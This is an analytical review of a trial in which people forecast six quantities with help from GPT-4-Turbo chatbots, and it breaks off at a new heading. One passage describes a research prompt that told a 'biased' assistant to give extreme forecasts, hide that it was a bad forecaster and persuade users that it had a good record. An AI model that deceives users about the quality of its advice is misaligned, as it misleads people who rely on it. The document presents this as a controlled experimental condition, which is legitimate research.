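# Accuracy gains for human forecasters assisted by language models

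## What the trial tested and how it was run

In November 2023, five researchers had 991 people forecast six quantities, including a share index and an exchange rate. People with a chatbot built on GPT-4-Turbo made errors about a quarter smaller than those of people with a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts. The gain appeared even when the researchers had instructed the GPT-4-Turbo chatbot to give bad advice.

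Philipp Schoenegger, Peter Park, Ezra Karger, Sean Trott and Philip Tetlock ran the trial, and *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park et al., 2024) describes it in full. GPT-4-Turbo is a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word, which enables it to hold a conversation. OpenAI released it two weeks before the trial.

### Forecasting by judgment

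In statistical forecasting, people fit a mathematical model to a series of past data and extend it. In judgmental forecasting, they reason from evidence that isn't in tables of numbers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, gives news articles and scientific reports as examples of such evidence, which forecasters combine with past experience. Someone forecasting whether a government will fall by June has little data to fit a model to, and has to consider how often such governments fall and what is different about this one.

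The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. If a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not, the squared differences are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and the score is their average, 0.065. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score most. For example, giving 80% to an event that does not happen produces a squared difference of 0.64. Someone who knows nothing about the questions can always score 0.25 by answering 50% to each one.

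IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2013 that used Brier scores to judge forecasts on more than 200 questions, on matters such as oil prices and clashes in the East China Sea. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe in *Forecasting Tournaments* how their team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Each year the project took the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them in separate teams. The superforecasters' accuracy did not fall back toward the average from one year to the next, although some of the experts the project consulted had expected it to. In the second year, their combined forecasts beat IARPA's accuracy goals for the fourth year.

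The project also trained some randomly chosen forecasters to avoid common errors of judgment, which gave them an advantage of about 10%. *Superforecasters*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of this research, lists overconfidence and base-rate neglect (ignoring how often similar events have happened before) among the errors the training covered. In the trial, the researchers instructed one chatbot to avoid these two errors and another to commit them.

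Combining people's forecasts also helps, partly for an arithmetic reason. On any one question, the median guess is at least as close to the truth as half of the group's guesses. If the truth lies above the median, everyone who guessed below the median is further off, and if it lies below, everyone who guessed above is further off. Individuals do well on some questions and badly on others, while the median is always in the better half, so over many questions it tends to be more accurate than most of the group. Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, tested this by giving about 170 medical students factual questions with numerical answers. The median ranked among the best 21% of students on their own first-year curriculum, the best 12% on general knowledge and the best 7% on astronomy.

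The mean ranked near the bottom in two of the three subjects and in the worst third in the other, because a few wild guesses can shift it by any amount. When students guessed the number of human genes (23,000 by the answer key), their median was 38,000 and their mean was more than a billion. The trial also let people type in any number, so wild guesses could distort its mean too. The median is only slightly more accurate than the individual guesses when everyone errs in the same direction, which could happen if everyone consults the same chatbot.

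### Why the questions concern the future

When a language model answers an exam question correctly, an examiner can hardly tell whether it worked the answer out or reproduced it from its training text. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, proposed forecasting as a way around this problem. Neither the model nor the researchers can know the outcome of an event that has not happened yet. Forecasting also suits tests of AI help because a chatbot cannot raise a person's accuracy by giving them a stored answer.

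Schoenegger and Park had entered GPT-4, the predecessor of GPT-4-Turbo, in a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus from July to October 2023. They instructed it to act as a superforecaster and gave it the background text that Metaculus supplied with each question. On 23 yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 averaged a Brier score of 0.20, against 0.07 for the median of the human forecasters on the same day (lower scores are better). GPT-4's score was not significantly better than the 0.25 it would have received by always answering 50% (p = 0.23). With only 23 questions, the comparison could easily have missed a modest ability, and GPT-4's forecasts were on the correct side of 50% for 16 of them. The evidence that GPT-4 did worse than the human crowd is stronger (p = 0.003).

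Schoenegger and colleagues thought that people might forecast better in conversation with a GPT-4 model, despite its poor record, because they could use it for whatever they found hardest, such as gathering background, checking an argument or turning a hunch into a number.

### Participants and pay

On 21 November 2023 the researchers recruited 1,152 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They randomly assigned them to a superforecasting assistant, a biased assistant or a control group with a weaker chatbot, in a ratio of 1.5 to 1 to 1. They had based the group sizes on a calculation that 492, 328 and 328 people would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, conventionally considered a small effect.

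The researchers then excluded 161 people (14%) who had failed an attention check, had not opened the page with their chatbot, or had opened it and gone no further. The remaining 991 had an average age of 43, and just under half were women. The exclusion rules were part of the preregistration, an analysis plan filed before the researchers had the data. But the exclusions came after random assignment, so they could have made the groups less alike if one chatbot put people off more than another.

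Each participant received $5, and three people drawn at random from the ten most accurate won $100 each. The researchers used a draw because a prize for the top scorer alone tempts people to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has a 0.8 chance of happening and one who believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a chance of 0.2. Reporting 0.95 instead would raise her estimated chance of winning to 0.8, because she would then win if the event happens.

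Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest without an element of chance can always make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy, and they designed lotteries that can. The trial's draw was cruder than theirs. Only the top ten participants, about one in a hundred, could win the prize money, so participants still had some reason to gamble on an unusual forecast. This incentive was the same in all three groups, so it should not favour one of them much.

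### The six questions

Every question asked for a quantity that would become known at the end of December, more than five weeks later:

1. the closing value of the Dow Jones Transportation Average, an index of US transport shares, on 29 December 2023;
2. the number of refugees and migrants arriving in Europe by sea across the Mediterranean during December;
3. Bitcoin's hash rate on 31 December, in terahashes per second (the trillions of calculations that the computers running the currency perform each second);
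4. the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide on 31 December;
5. the number of AI papers appearing during December on arXiv, a server for research preprints;
6. the price of one US dollar in Russian rubles at the close of 30 December.

Participants could enter any number. They first read that the researchers would score them by the distance between their forecast and the true value, and had to pass a one-question quiz on the scoring.

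These questions differ somewhat from those in a geopolitical tournament. Forecasters can usually get close on the share index or the ruble, even without much skill at judgment, by looking up the current value and expecting little change in five weeks. But someone who has never heard of a hash rate may be wrong about it by orders of magnitude. With only six questions, a single odd one also makes up a sixth of the average.

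### The three chatbots

All participants received a link to a web page that looked like ChatGPT. They had to exchange at least one message with the chatbot and could use it as much as they wished after that, up to an undisclosed limit of 25 messages. The researchers set the limit to keep people from using the chatbot for personal purposes.

The superforecasting assistant and the biased assistant both used GPT-4-Turbo, with training data that ended in April 2023. The model had no internet access and received only its instructions and what the participant typed, so it could not look up that week's exchange rate. Newer models have long superseded it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professional forecasters' lead over the ten best AI systems in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament was too small to distinguish from chance.

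The two assistants differed only in their prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The researchers instructed the superforecasting assistant to follow good forecasting practice. It was to start with the base rate for a class of similar past events, adjust for the specifics of the present case, give the best arguments for and against its estimate, and finish with a number and a range of uncertainty. The prompt also included the "10 commandments" from *Superforecasting*, a book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, with advice such as breaking a hard problem into tractable parts.

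The prompt for the biased assistant reversed this practice. It told the model to take an extreme personal view, ignore base rates and contrary evidence, admit no uncertainty, and make forecasts very different from any historical trend. The model was also told to present its forecasts as reasonable, to "try to hide that you are biased and a bad forecaster", and to persuade people that it was a superforecaster with a good record. Every forecast had to include a number and an argument. Schoenegger and colleagues called this assistant "biased" in the first version of their paper and "noisy" in the revised version.

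The control group used a chatbot running on DaVinci-003, a much smaller and weaker model, which was instructed to be helpful but to give no forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues chose this over a group with no chatbot because having to open a page and converse may make people think harder about the questions, and any resulting gain in accuracy could have been mistaken for an effect of the AI. They judged DaVinci-003 to be about as capable as the free chatbots available at the time.

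No one in the trial forecast without AI, so the results cannot rule out that all three chatbots made people's forecasts less accurate and that GPT-4-Turbo merely reduced accuracy the least. Schoenegger and colleagues concede this possibility but think it unlikely. The control chatbot was also a weaker model than the other two and, unlike them, refused to forecast, so the trial cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

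### The assistants' own forecasts

To check that the prompts worked as intended, the researchers gave each GPT-4-Turbo assistant only the text of the six questions and compared its answers with what later happened.

| Quantity | Superforecasting assistant, deviation from truth | Biased assistant, deviation from truth |
|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | −5.65% | +13.22% |
| Mediterranean sea arrivals | +19.88% | +470.84% |
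| Bitcoin hash rate | −48.90% | +57.24% |
| Commercial flights | −3.76% | +46.12% |
| AI papers on arXiv | −55.05% | +322.48% |
| US dollar in rubles | −15.20% | +69.61% |

The superforecasting assistant came closer than the biased assistant on all six questions, but by very different margins. On Mediterranean arrivals its error was less than a twentieth of the biased assistant's, while on the hash rate it was too low by almost as much as the biased assistant was too high. It put the number of AI papers at less than half the true figure. A model whose information stops in April will probably underestimate quantities that grow fast, and five of its six forecasts were too low, while all six of the biased assistant's were too high.

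These figures do not measure the advice participants received. The researchers set GPT-4-Turbo to vary its wording and numbers somewhat between conversations. Many participants also did more than ask for a number, and the chat logs contain longer exchanges as well as plain requests for forecasts.

### What the researchers expected

Schoenegger and colleagues preregistered four null hypotheses (statements of no effect). The first was that neither GPT-4-Turbo assistant would change individual accuracy relative to the control group. They expected to reject it, predicting that both assistants would improve accuracy and that the superforecasting assistant would help more than the biased one.

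They also tested whether the assistants helped skilled and unskilled forecasters equally, using a short set of preliminary questions to tell the two groups apart. They predicted a larger gain for the less skilled, because earlier experiments with customer-support agents, management consultants and programmers had found that AI helped the weakest performers most.

The researchers feared that the group's median forecast might become less accurate even as individual forecasts improved, because forecasts are less independent when many people take their number from the same assistant. The last hypothesis concerned question difficulty. Some of the control participants had rated Mediterranean arrivals and the Bitcoin hash rate the hardest of the six questions, and the researchers compared these two with the other four. People might rely more on the chatbot for hard questions, which would help or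 hurt depending on how good its answers were, and the researchers did not predict which would happen.

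## How large the gain was, and why a biased assistant also produced one

To average accuracy over the six questions, the researchers had to put different units on one scale and keep a handful of absurd answers from swamping everyone else's. Schoenegger and colleagues converted each forecast into a standardized error, in four steps:

1. They took the absolute error, which is the distance between the forecast and the true value in either direction.
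2. They winsorized the errors at 5%, replacing the largest and smallest 5% with the values at the edges of the remaining range.
3. They divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on the same question.
4. They limited the results once more, at three standard deviations.

A participant's score is the average of their six standardized errors, and lower is better. Suppose the true value is 100 and two people forecast 130 and 50,000. Their errors are 30 and 49,900. If the upper 5% limit is 400, the second error is reduced to 400. If the control group's standard deviation is 200, dividing both errors by it gives standardized errors of 0.15 and 2.

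Schoenegger and colleagues must have capped the extreme errors in the second step, although they describe it as "removing" extreme values. One of their analyses has 5,946 observations, exactly six for each of the 991 participants, so they kept the extreme errors in the data.

The second step also departs from the preregistered plan, which was to winsorize only the control group. The researchers extended it to all three groups because, under the original plan, the groups differed by up to three orders of magnitude on some questions. The change is sensible, since the plan would have limited extreme answers in only one group. But the researchers made it after seeing the data, and they do not report the results under the original plan. In the first version of the paper, Schoenegger and colleagues called the 5% step preregistered and did not mention a change.

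They also don't say whether they calculated the 5% limits for all participants together or for each group separately, which could matter a lot. With separate limits, a group in which 4% of people gave wildly high answers would have all of those errors pulled back to an ordinary size, but if 8% of the group gave such answers, the limit itself would be enormous.

### The average gain

The mean standardized error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.64 with the biased assistant. The published gains are the reduction in error as a share of the control group's error, which is (0.89 − 0.68) / 0.89 = 24% for the superforecasting assistant and (0.89 − 0.64) / 0.89 = 28% for the biased one.

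Both differences from the control group are statistically significant (p < .001). Their 95% confidence intervals correspond to gains of roughly 16% to 31% for the superforecasting assistant and 19% to 36% for the biased one. The researchers had predicted that the superforecasting assistant would help more, but the group with the biased assistant scored 0.04 better, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .391).

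These intervals allow for luck in who took part. They do not allow for luck in the choice of questions, which is probably the larger worry with only six of them. The results differ a lot from one question to the next:

| Mean standardized error | Control group | Superforecasting assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Mediterranean sea arrivals | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
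| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers on arXiv | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| US dollar in rubles | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| All six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

People with the superforecasting assistant did better than the control group on every question except the hash rate. The biased assistant's gain was more concentrated, with about nine tenths of it coming from the questions on the hash rate, the share index and the flights. Its users hardly differed from the control group on Mediterranean arrivals and did worse on the ruble.

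The gain over the control group does not depend on any single question, however. Leaving out any one of the six questions and averaging the other five gives a gain of between 18% and 41% for the superforecasting assistant and between 23% and 34% for the biased one. The ranking of the two assistants depends much more on which questions are included.

### The hash-rate question

The hash rate question accounts for more than a third of the control group's total error and about half of the superforecasting group's. Without it, the mean errors are 0.67 for the control group, 0.40 for the group with the superforecasting assistant and 0.47 for the group with the biased assistant. Schoenegger and colleagues report these as gains of 41% and 29% over the control group. The superforecasting group is then significantly more accurate than the biased group (p = .024), as they had predicted.

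This analysis is exploratory because the researchers decided to drop the question after seeing that it behaved oddly. The p-value of .024 is therefore weaker evidence than if they had planned the comparison in advance. They consider the exclusion plausible but say that it needs replication.

Something may well have gone wrong with the question about Bitcoin's hash rate. The median forecast was 100,000 times higher in the biased group. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that many people confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars. Users of the biased assistant were at most half as likely as the others to enter a figure that could have been a price. The researchers are unsure of the mechanism, though, and write that the biased group did better "by simply having higher predictions".

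The scoring rule helps explain why higher forecasts scored better. A positive forecast that is too low can't miss by more than the true value, so someone who enters a thousandth of the hash rate (a 99.9% error) gets practically the same score as someone who enters a millionth (a 99.9999% error). When the researchers asked the biased assistant directly, its forecast was 57% too high. Anyone who was about to enter a price, and so miss by almost 100%, would have cut their error by more than two fifths by copying that forecast instead.

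People also tend to underestimate large quantities when they understand the question. In *Crowd control*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) asked 216 students to estimate 36 quantities, from moderately large to very large. The logarithm of the median guess was about 0.9 times the logarithm of the true value. If the true value were one million (10⁶), the median guess would be about 250,000 (10⁵·⁴).

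In *The impact of incorrect social information on collective wisdom in human groups*, Jayles, Escobedo and colleagues (2020) had already shown without AI that wrong numbers can offset this tendency. Their 180 participants estimated 32 quantities, saw an average of one or three earlier answers, and then estimated again. The researchers had secretly mixed in artificial answers at chosen distances from the truth. Accuracy improved most when the artificial answers were too high, more than when they were correct. Many people moved only part of the way toward the number they saw, so a number above the truth brought them closer to the truth than the correct number would have.

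The biased assistant's direct forecasts were too high on all six questions, so its users may have benefited in the same way on the hash rate question. The two cases are only loosely comparable, because Jayles and colleagues measured errors in orders of magnitude and asked about existing facts.

### Fewer wild answers

Underestimation cannot explain the results for the number of commercial flights, where the biased assistant's direct forecast was 46% too high and the superforecasting assistant's was only 4% too low. Yet users of the biased assistant had a mean error of 0.03, compared with 0.15 for users of the superforecasting assistant and 0.39 for the control group.

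Forecasts can be poor and still have a standardized error of 0.03 if the control group's errors varied very widely. Suppose that users of the biased assistant typically missed by as much as the assistant did. Then 0.03 standard deviations equal 46% of the true number of flights, so one standard deviation is about fifteen times the true number. Only people who entered far too many flights could have produced a spread that large, because a forecast that is too low misses by at most the true number. On this reading, the biased assistant gave its users an inaccurate number of roughly the right size, which was enough to keep them from entering a wildly inaccurate one.

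An observation in the paper's appendix supports the idea. Schoenegger and colleagues write that most of the biased group's advantage over both other groups came from having fewer forecasts at the winsorized limit, where the scoring capped the largest errors.

An invented example shows how bad advice can lower the mean error in this way. Ten people forecast without help. Nine of them miss by 10 and one misses by 1,000, so their mean error is 109 and their median error is 10. Ten similar people all copy an assistant's forecast, which is off by 46, so their mean and median errors are both 46. The assistant has reduced the mean error by 58%, but nine of the ten people who used it are less accurate than they would have been without it.

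If something like this happened in the trial, the biased assistant should look good on means and bad on medians. The researchers did calculate medians, to test whether people who share an assistant make a worse crowd. They took a median for each group on each question and averaged the medians over the questions:

| Standardized error | Control group | Superforecasting assistant | Biased assistant |
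|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Mean, without the hash rate | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Average of medians, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average of medians, without the hash rate | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, the biased assistant is also best on medians, and the superforecasting assistant does not differ reliably from the control group. But the hash rate question dominates these averages even more than it dominates the means. The bottom two rows imply that the median on that question alone was about 2.6 in the control and superforecasting groups and 1.1 in the biased group.

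On the five questions other than the hash rate, the biased group's average of medians is nearly twice the control group's (0.28 against 0.15), with confidence intervals far apart, but its mean error is 30% lower. The invented example has the same pattern. The control group's mean error of 0.67 is also more than four times its average of medians, which suggests that most people were fairly close and a minority were very far off.

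The group using the superforecasting assistant does better than the control group on both measures when the hash rate question is excluded. The median is 0.11 with the assistant and 0.15 in the control group, but the researchers do not consider this difference significant.

### An ambiguity in the crowd test

Schoenegger and colleagues say they tested median forecasts, but they also write that they took the median of each "dependent variable", which in this paper normally means the error. The median forecast's error can differ widely from the median error. If four people forecast 80, 90, 110 and 120 and the truth is 100, the median forecast is exactly right, while the median error is 15.

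If the figures are medians of errors, they describe the typical participant and fit the invented example directly, but the test has little to do with crowds because it doesn't capture how errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the figures are errors of median forecasts, the test measures the crowd, and the biased group's poor result on five questions could come from everyone erring in the same direction.

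The researchers had predicted that the assistants would make crowd forecasts less accurate. In the preregistered analysis, the result for the biased assistant was in the opposite direction. An exploratory analysis that excluded the hash rate question supported the prediction, but only for that assistant. The researchers conclude that the assistants did not consistently make crowd forecasts worse and otherwise take no position, which seems right given the conflicting results.

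### Numbers or deliberation

Schoenegger and colleagues explain the biased assistant's effect differently, arguing that much of the benefit may come from the conversation itself. A capable model that discusses forecasts, puts numbers on uncertainty and answers objections could make people deliberate more, even if its own forecasts are poor. In the first version of the paper, they concluded that the main effect was "not the model's prediction capabilities, but rather something else". In the revised version, they say only that these capabilities are not the whole explanation.

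The trial did not measure deliberation, so the case for this account rests on the similar average accuracy of the two assistants' users. That similarity depends heavily on the hash rate question, and the results by question suggest that the assistants' forecasts affected users' accuracy. Users of the biased assistant did better than users of the superforecasting assistant on the share index, the flights and the hash rate, the three questions on which the biased assistant's direct forecasts were least wrong (off by 13%, 46% and 57%). They did worse on the ruble, the AI papers and the Mediterranean arrivals, where its forecasts were off by 70%, 322% and 471%. A split this neat would arise by chance one time in twenty, so it is only suggestive, but there is no obvious reason to expect it if the gain came from conversation alone.

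The order-of-magnitude explanation is inferred from published averages, and one result doesn't fit it well. When asked directly, the superforecasting assistant gave a hash rate that was 49% too low, which is also the right order of magnitude, yet its users did slightly worse on that question than the control group. Either most of them never asked for the number, or they didn't trust it, or the assistant gave other numbers in conversation. The biased assistant was instructed to give a number with every forecast and to persuade people that it had a good record, so its users may have been more willing to copy its numbers. Researchers could check the chat logs to see whether they were.

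A later pilot study offers some evidence about conversation without numbers. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had small teams in Berkeley discuss yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a betting site for future events, and enter individual forecasts. One pool of 30 people used a model that withheld answers and prompted them to reason. In that pool, the participants whom Ming identified as inclined to copy a model's answer did about as well as people with no AI, with a Brier score of 0.149 against 0.147. People of the same type who could copy answers from ordinary models scored 0.104.

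About nine of the 30 people reasoned back and forth with the model that withheld answers, and scored 0.042. Deliberation may have helped them, or they may already have been good forecasters. The comparison is rough because Ming sorted people into types afterwards, ran this pool separately from the main study and gave it a weak model.

Both explanations could be partly true. For the biased assistant, the number it gave users seems to me the better supported explanation, since it accounts for the capped errors and the gap between means and medians. Users of the superforecasting assistant improved on five questions even with the hash rate question excluded, but the published results do not show how much of that gain came from better numbers and how much from better thinking.

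### What the control group can show

The trial measured gains over a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts, so someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot or work alone needs a different comparison.

In Ming's pilot, the 35 people who worked without AI had a Brier score of 0.147. The 42 people with an ordinary language model averaged about 0.136, a much smaller gain than the trial's, although the two measures are not strictly comparable. Nine of the 42 mainly used the model to check a guess they had already made, and they scored 0.317, which is worse than answering 50% every time. This is weak evidence because the group was so small, but it makes it harder to assume that using a chatbot does no harm. If DaVinci-003 made some of the control group's forecasts worse in a similar way, the trial overstates how much people would gain compared with working alone.

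The study could have answered most of this with two more groups. A group with no chatbot would have shown whether the assistants helped at all, and a group with a GPT-4-Turbo chatbot that discussed the questions but gave no forecasts would have shown how much of the assistants' effect came from the forecasts they gave.

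## Who gains, and whether the pair beats the AI alone

An average gain of a quarter could reflect small gains for everyone or large gains for some. Schoenegger and colleagues expected weaker forecasters to gain most, as weaker performers had in earlier studies of creative writers, office workers drafting memos and law students sitting exams. People in such studies can replace their own work with the model's, which helps more when their own work is poor. If two forecasters would miss by 5 and 11 on their own, and both copy an assistant that misses by 4, the first improves by 1 and the second by 7.

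There was also some reason to expect the opposite, since weaker performers may be worse at noticing when a model is wrong, and a radiology experiment had found no improvement in diagnoses when people worked with AI.

### Skilled and less skilled forecasters

Before the main questions, participants gave probabilities for three events happening by the end of December: the US petrol price exceeding $4 a gallon, an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more somewhere in the world, and Mike Johnson ceasing to be Speaker of the US House of Representatives. They also guessed the average probability other participants would give for each event.

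The researchers calculated a Brier score for the probabilities. They scored the guesses about other people by taking the square root of the summed squared differences from the true averages. Someone who was off by 10, 10 and 20 percentage points would score √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.24. They ranked everyone on both measures, combined the ranks and classed the top half as higher-skilled.

A regression then estimated how much each assistant reduced the error of the lower-skilled half, and how much this reduction differed for the higher-skilled half. The difference, called an interaction, was 0.004 for the superforecasting assistant (p = .951) and 0.001 for the biased assistant (p = .985), which is practically zero. The first version of the paper had larger interactions of 0.09 and 0.05, though neither was significant (p = .103 and p = .383). Adding up the coefficients gives the average error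 of each half:

| Mean standardized error | Control group | Superforecasting assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, lower-skilled half | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| First version, higher-skilled half | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Revised version, lower-skilled half | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Revised version, higher-skilled half | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Schoenegger and colleagues count the revised result as evidence against the idea that AI mainly helps the less skilled. I think that conclusion is too strong, because the test could easily have missed such a pattern. The interactions have a standard error of 0.06, so the true difference between the halves could be about 0.12 in either direction, more than half of the superforecasting assistant's average gain of 0.21. For example, the lower-skilled half could have gained 0.27 and the higher-skilled half 0.15.

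The two halves also differed little to begin with. In the revised version, the higher-skilled half of the control group had an error only 0.06 lower than the other half, which could be due to chance (p = .232). If an assistant had made both halves equally accurate, the interaction would have been 0.06, or one standard error, and the trial would probably not have detected it. For an 80% chance of detection, the interaction would have to be about 0.17, nearly three times the gap between the halves.

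The gap may be small because three questions are too few to identify skill, as the researchers acknowledge. One of the three mostly tests whether people know that an earthquake of magnitude 5 happens somewhere almost every day. Putting people in the wrong half shrinks any measured difference in gains. If the label is right for three people in four, the measured difference between the halves is half the true one.

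In the first version, the label did predict accuracy in the control group (p = .025), and the superforecasting assistant nearly closed the gap, as the researchers had expected. Schoenegger and colleagues changed the scoring between the two versions, but the control group's mean error rose only from 0.82 to 0.89. That seems too small to remove an interaction of 0.09, so they may also have changed how they sorted people.

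### Hard and easy questions

Neither assistant's effect differed significantly between the two hard questions and the four easier ones (p = .067 for the superforecasting assistant and p = .500 for the biased one). The hard questions were about Mediterranean arrivals and the Bitcoin hash rate.

With the hash rate question excluded, the superforecasting assistant helped somewhat more on hard questions than on easier ones (p = .055), and the biased assistant helped less (p = .004). But that leaves only one hard question, on Mediterranean arrivals. The superforecasting assistant's direct forecast for that question was far closer to the truth than the biased assistant's, which could explain the result even if difficulty has no general effect.

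### How people use the model

Ming's pilot with Polymarket questions, published in July 2026, suggests that the way people use a model may matter more than their ability. The main study had 26 teams of three people. Fourteen of the teams had access to one of four language models. Each team discussed ten questions from a pool of 30 about economics, international relations and business. Ming also had the models forecast all 30 questions on their own.

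The table separates the three styles of working into which Ming sorted the people with AI. It gives Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% scores 25:

| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to confirm a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
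| Models alone, average of four | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's own probabilities | – | 3.5 |

The average error for everyone with AI is (24 × 10.4 + 9 × 31.7 + 9 × 3.8) / 42 ≈ 13.6, which doesn't match the average for any of the three styles. The nine people who sought confirmation account for half of the total error, and without them the average would be 8.6. A trial that reported only the overall mean, as most do, would suggest that AI makes little difference.

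Even with the models' help, 33 of the 42 people had worse average scores than the models did alone. The people who adopted the model's answer scored 10.4, which is worse than the 7.1 that the weakest model, Llama 3.1, scored by itself. They can't simply have copied the forecasts that Ming obtained. They may have asked in a way that produced worse answers, or changed the numbers before entering them.

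The nine people who reasoned with the model scored 3.8, better than the best models, which scored 4.6, but their advantage over the average of the four models falls just short of significance (p = .06). Ming writes that they "matched or exceeded" the market, but the market did slightly better, scoring 3.5. Ming doesn't say whether participants could look up the market's probabilities, and anyone who copied those would have scored about 3.5.

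The nine people who reasoned with the model could have come from as few as three teams, and teammates who discuss a question don't make independent forecasts. Ming doesn't say whether the teams were assigned at random. The nine also scored higher than the other AI users on intellectual humility, curiosity and taking other people's perspectives, so telling everyone to work the way they did might not produce the same accuracy.

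The trial couldn't settle whether AI helps less able forecasters more, but Ming's results offer some evidence. Among people without AI, those with higher cognitive ability forecast better (a correlation of about −0.45 between ability and error). Among people with AI, the correlation was only −0.10. This difference is consistent with AI helping the less able more, but with groups this small, two correlations would differ by this much by chance about one time in ten.

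### People with AI against AI alone

Schoenegger and colleagues' trial can't show whether people improved on the assistants' forecasts, because the researchers did not score the assistants on the same scale as the participants. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that having a human involved significantly improved the model's forecasts, but they dropped this claim from the revised version.

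Both versions compare forecasting with chess. By their account, people were much stronger than computers until 1994, a person could still improve a computer's play until about 2004, and computers have been much stronger since. If forecasting develops the same way, any advantage of pairing people with AI will be temporary.

The largest review of human-AI combinations, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, is from 2024, so it covers much weaker AI than today's. It pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives its main results. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

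In Ming's pilot, the AI was much stronger than people working alone. Whether AI beats the best human forecasters is less settled. Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) describes AI as already better than humans at forecasting geopolitical events. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes in *Not So Fast* that AI has caught up with them.

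A person who forecasts less accurately than an AI can still, in principle, improve on the AI's forecasts. Suppose the AI typically misses by 1 and the person by 2, and their errors are uncorrelated. The AI's mean squared error is 1. A plain average of the two forecasts is worse, with a mean squared error of (1² + 2²) / 4 = 1.25. But giving the AI's forecast a weight of 0.8 and the person's 0.2 lowers the error to 0.8² × 1² + 0.2² × 2² = 0.80, which is better than the AI alone. The person therefore has to know how little weight to give their own forecast. If their errors have a correlation above 0.5, giving the person's forecast any positive weight makes the result worse than the AI's forecast alone.

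In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found a correlation of 0.22 between the errors of people and GPT-5 models when both predicted the results of 43 survey experiments. People were more accurate than the models, and a cautious combination of the two reduced people's error (after recalibration) by less than 3%. On questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, the correlation was 0.96. I would not rely on that figure, because the human forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.51, about twice what people would get by always answering 50%. A mistake in matching forecasts to outcomes could produce both the large errors and the high correlation.

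*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), describes a contest to predict which of 30 Kickstarter projects would raise the most money. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, and the best human investor's had 0.45. Simply combining the two rankings gave 0.67, lower than the model's alone. The researchers merged the rankings afterwards, so this doesn't test what the investor could have done in conversation with the model.

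A person and a model working together sometimes do better than either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's advice scored 0.534, compared with 0.484 for the better of people alone and the model alone (higher is better). Ordering stock involves deciding how to respond to demand as well as predicting it, so the result may not carry over to pure forecasting.

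Searches of arXiv and the web, which did not cover forecasting journals, found no randomized trial since 2025 that compared forecasts by people alone, AI alone and both together. Two experiments come fairly close.

In 2023, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues ran markets in which researchers, trading algorithms or both bet on whether published studies would replicate, as reported in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026). Across 15 studies in economics, sociology and psychology, the mean absolute error averaged 0.44 for people, 0.48 for algorithms and 0.45 for mixed markets. None did well, since always answering 50% would give an error of 0.50. Mixed markets did best in economics and sociology, while people alone were clearly best in psychology. The algorithms were not language models, and five studies per field are too few to show which kind of market is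 most accurate.

The other experiment did assign people at random, but only to work with or without a model. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, Kanis and colleagues (2026) had 348 people with business experience watch two startups' pitches and pick the one that would succeed. Some could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers instructed to give weighted pros and cons. Combining the timed and untimed conditions, 65% of people with the model chose correctly, compared with 58% of those without it.

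This difference is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 18 percentage points. All participants judged the same pair of startups, so the experiment amounts to a single forecasting question. It offers only weak evidence on whether a model can help by discussing a question without forecasting the answer.

### Whether models' errors spread to human forecasters

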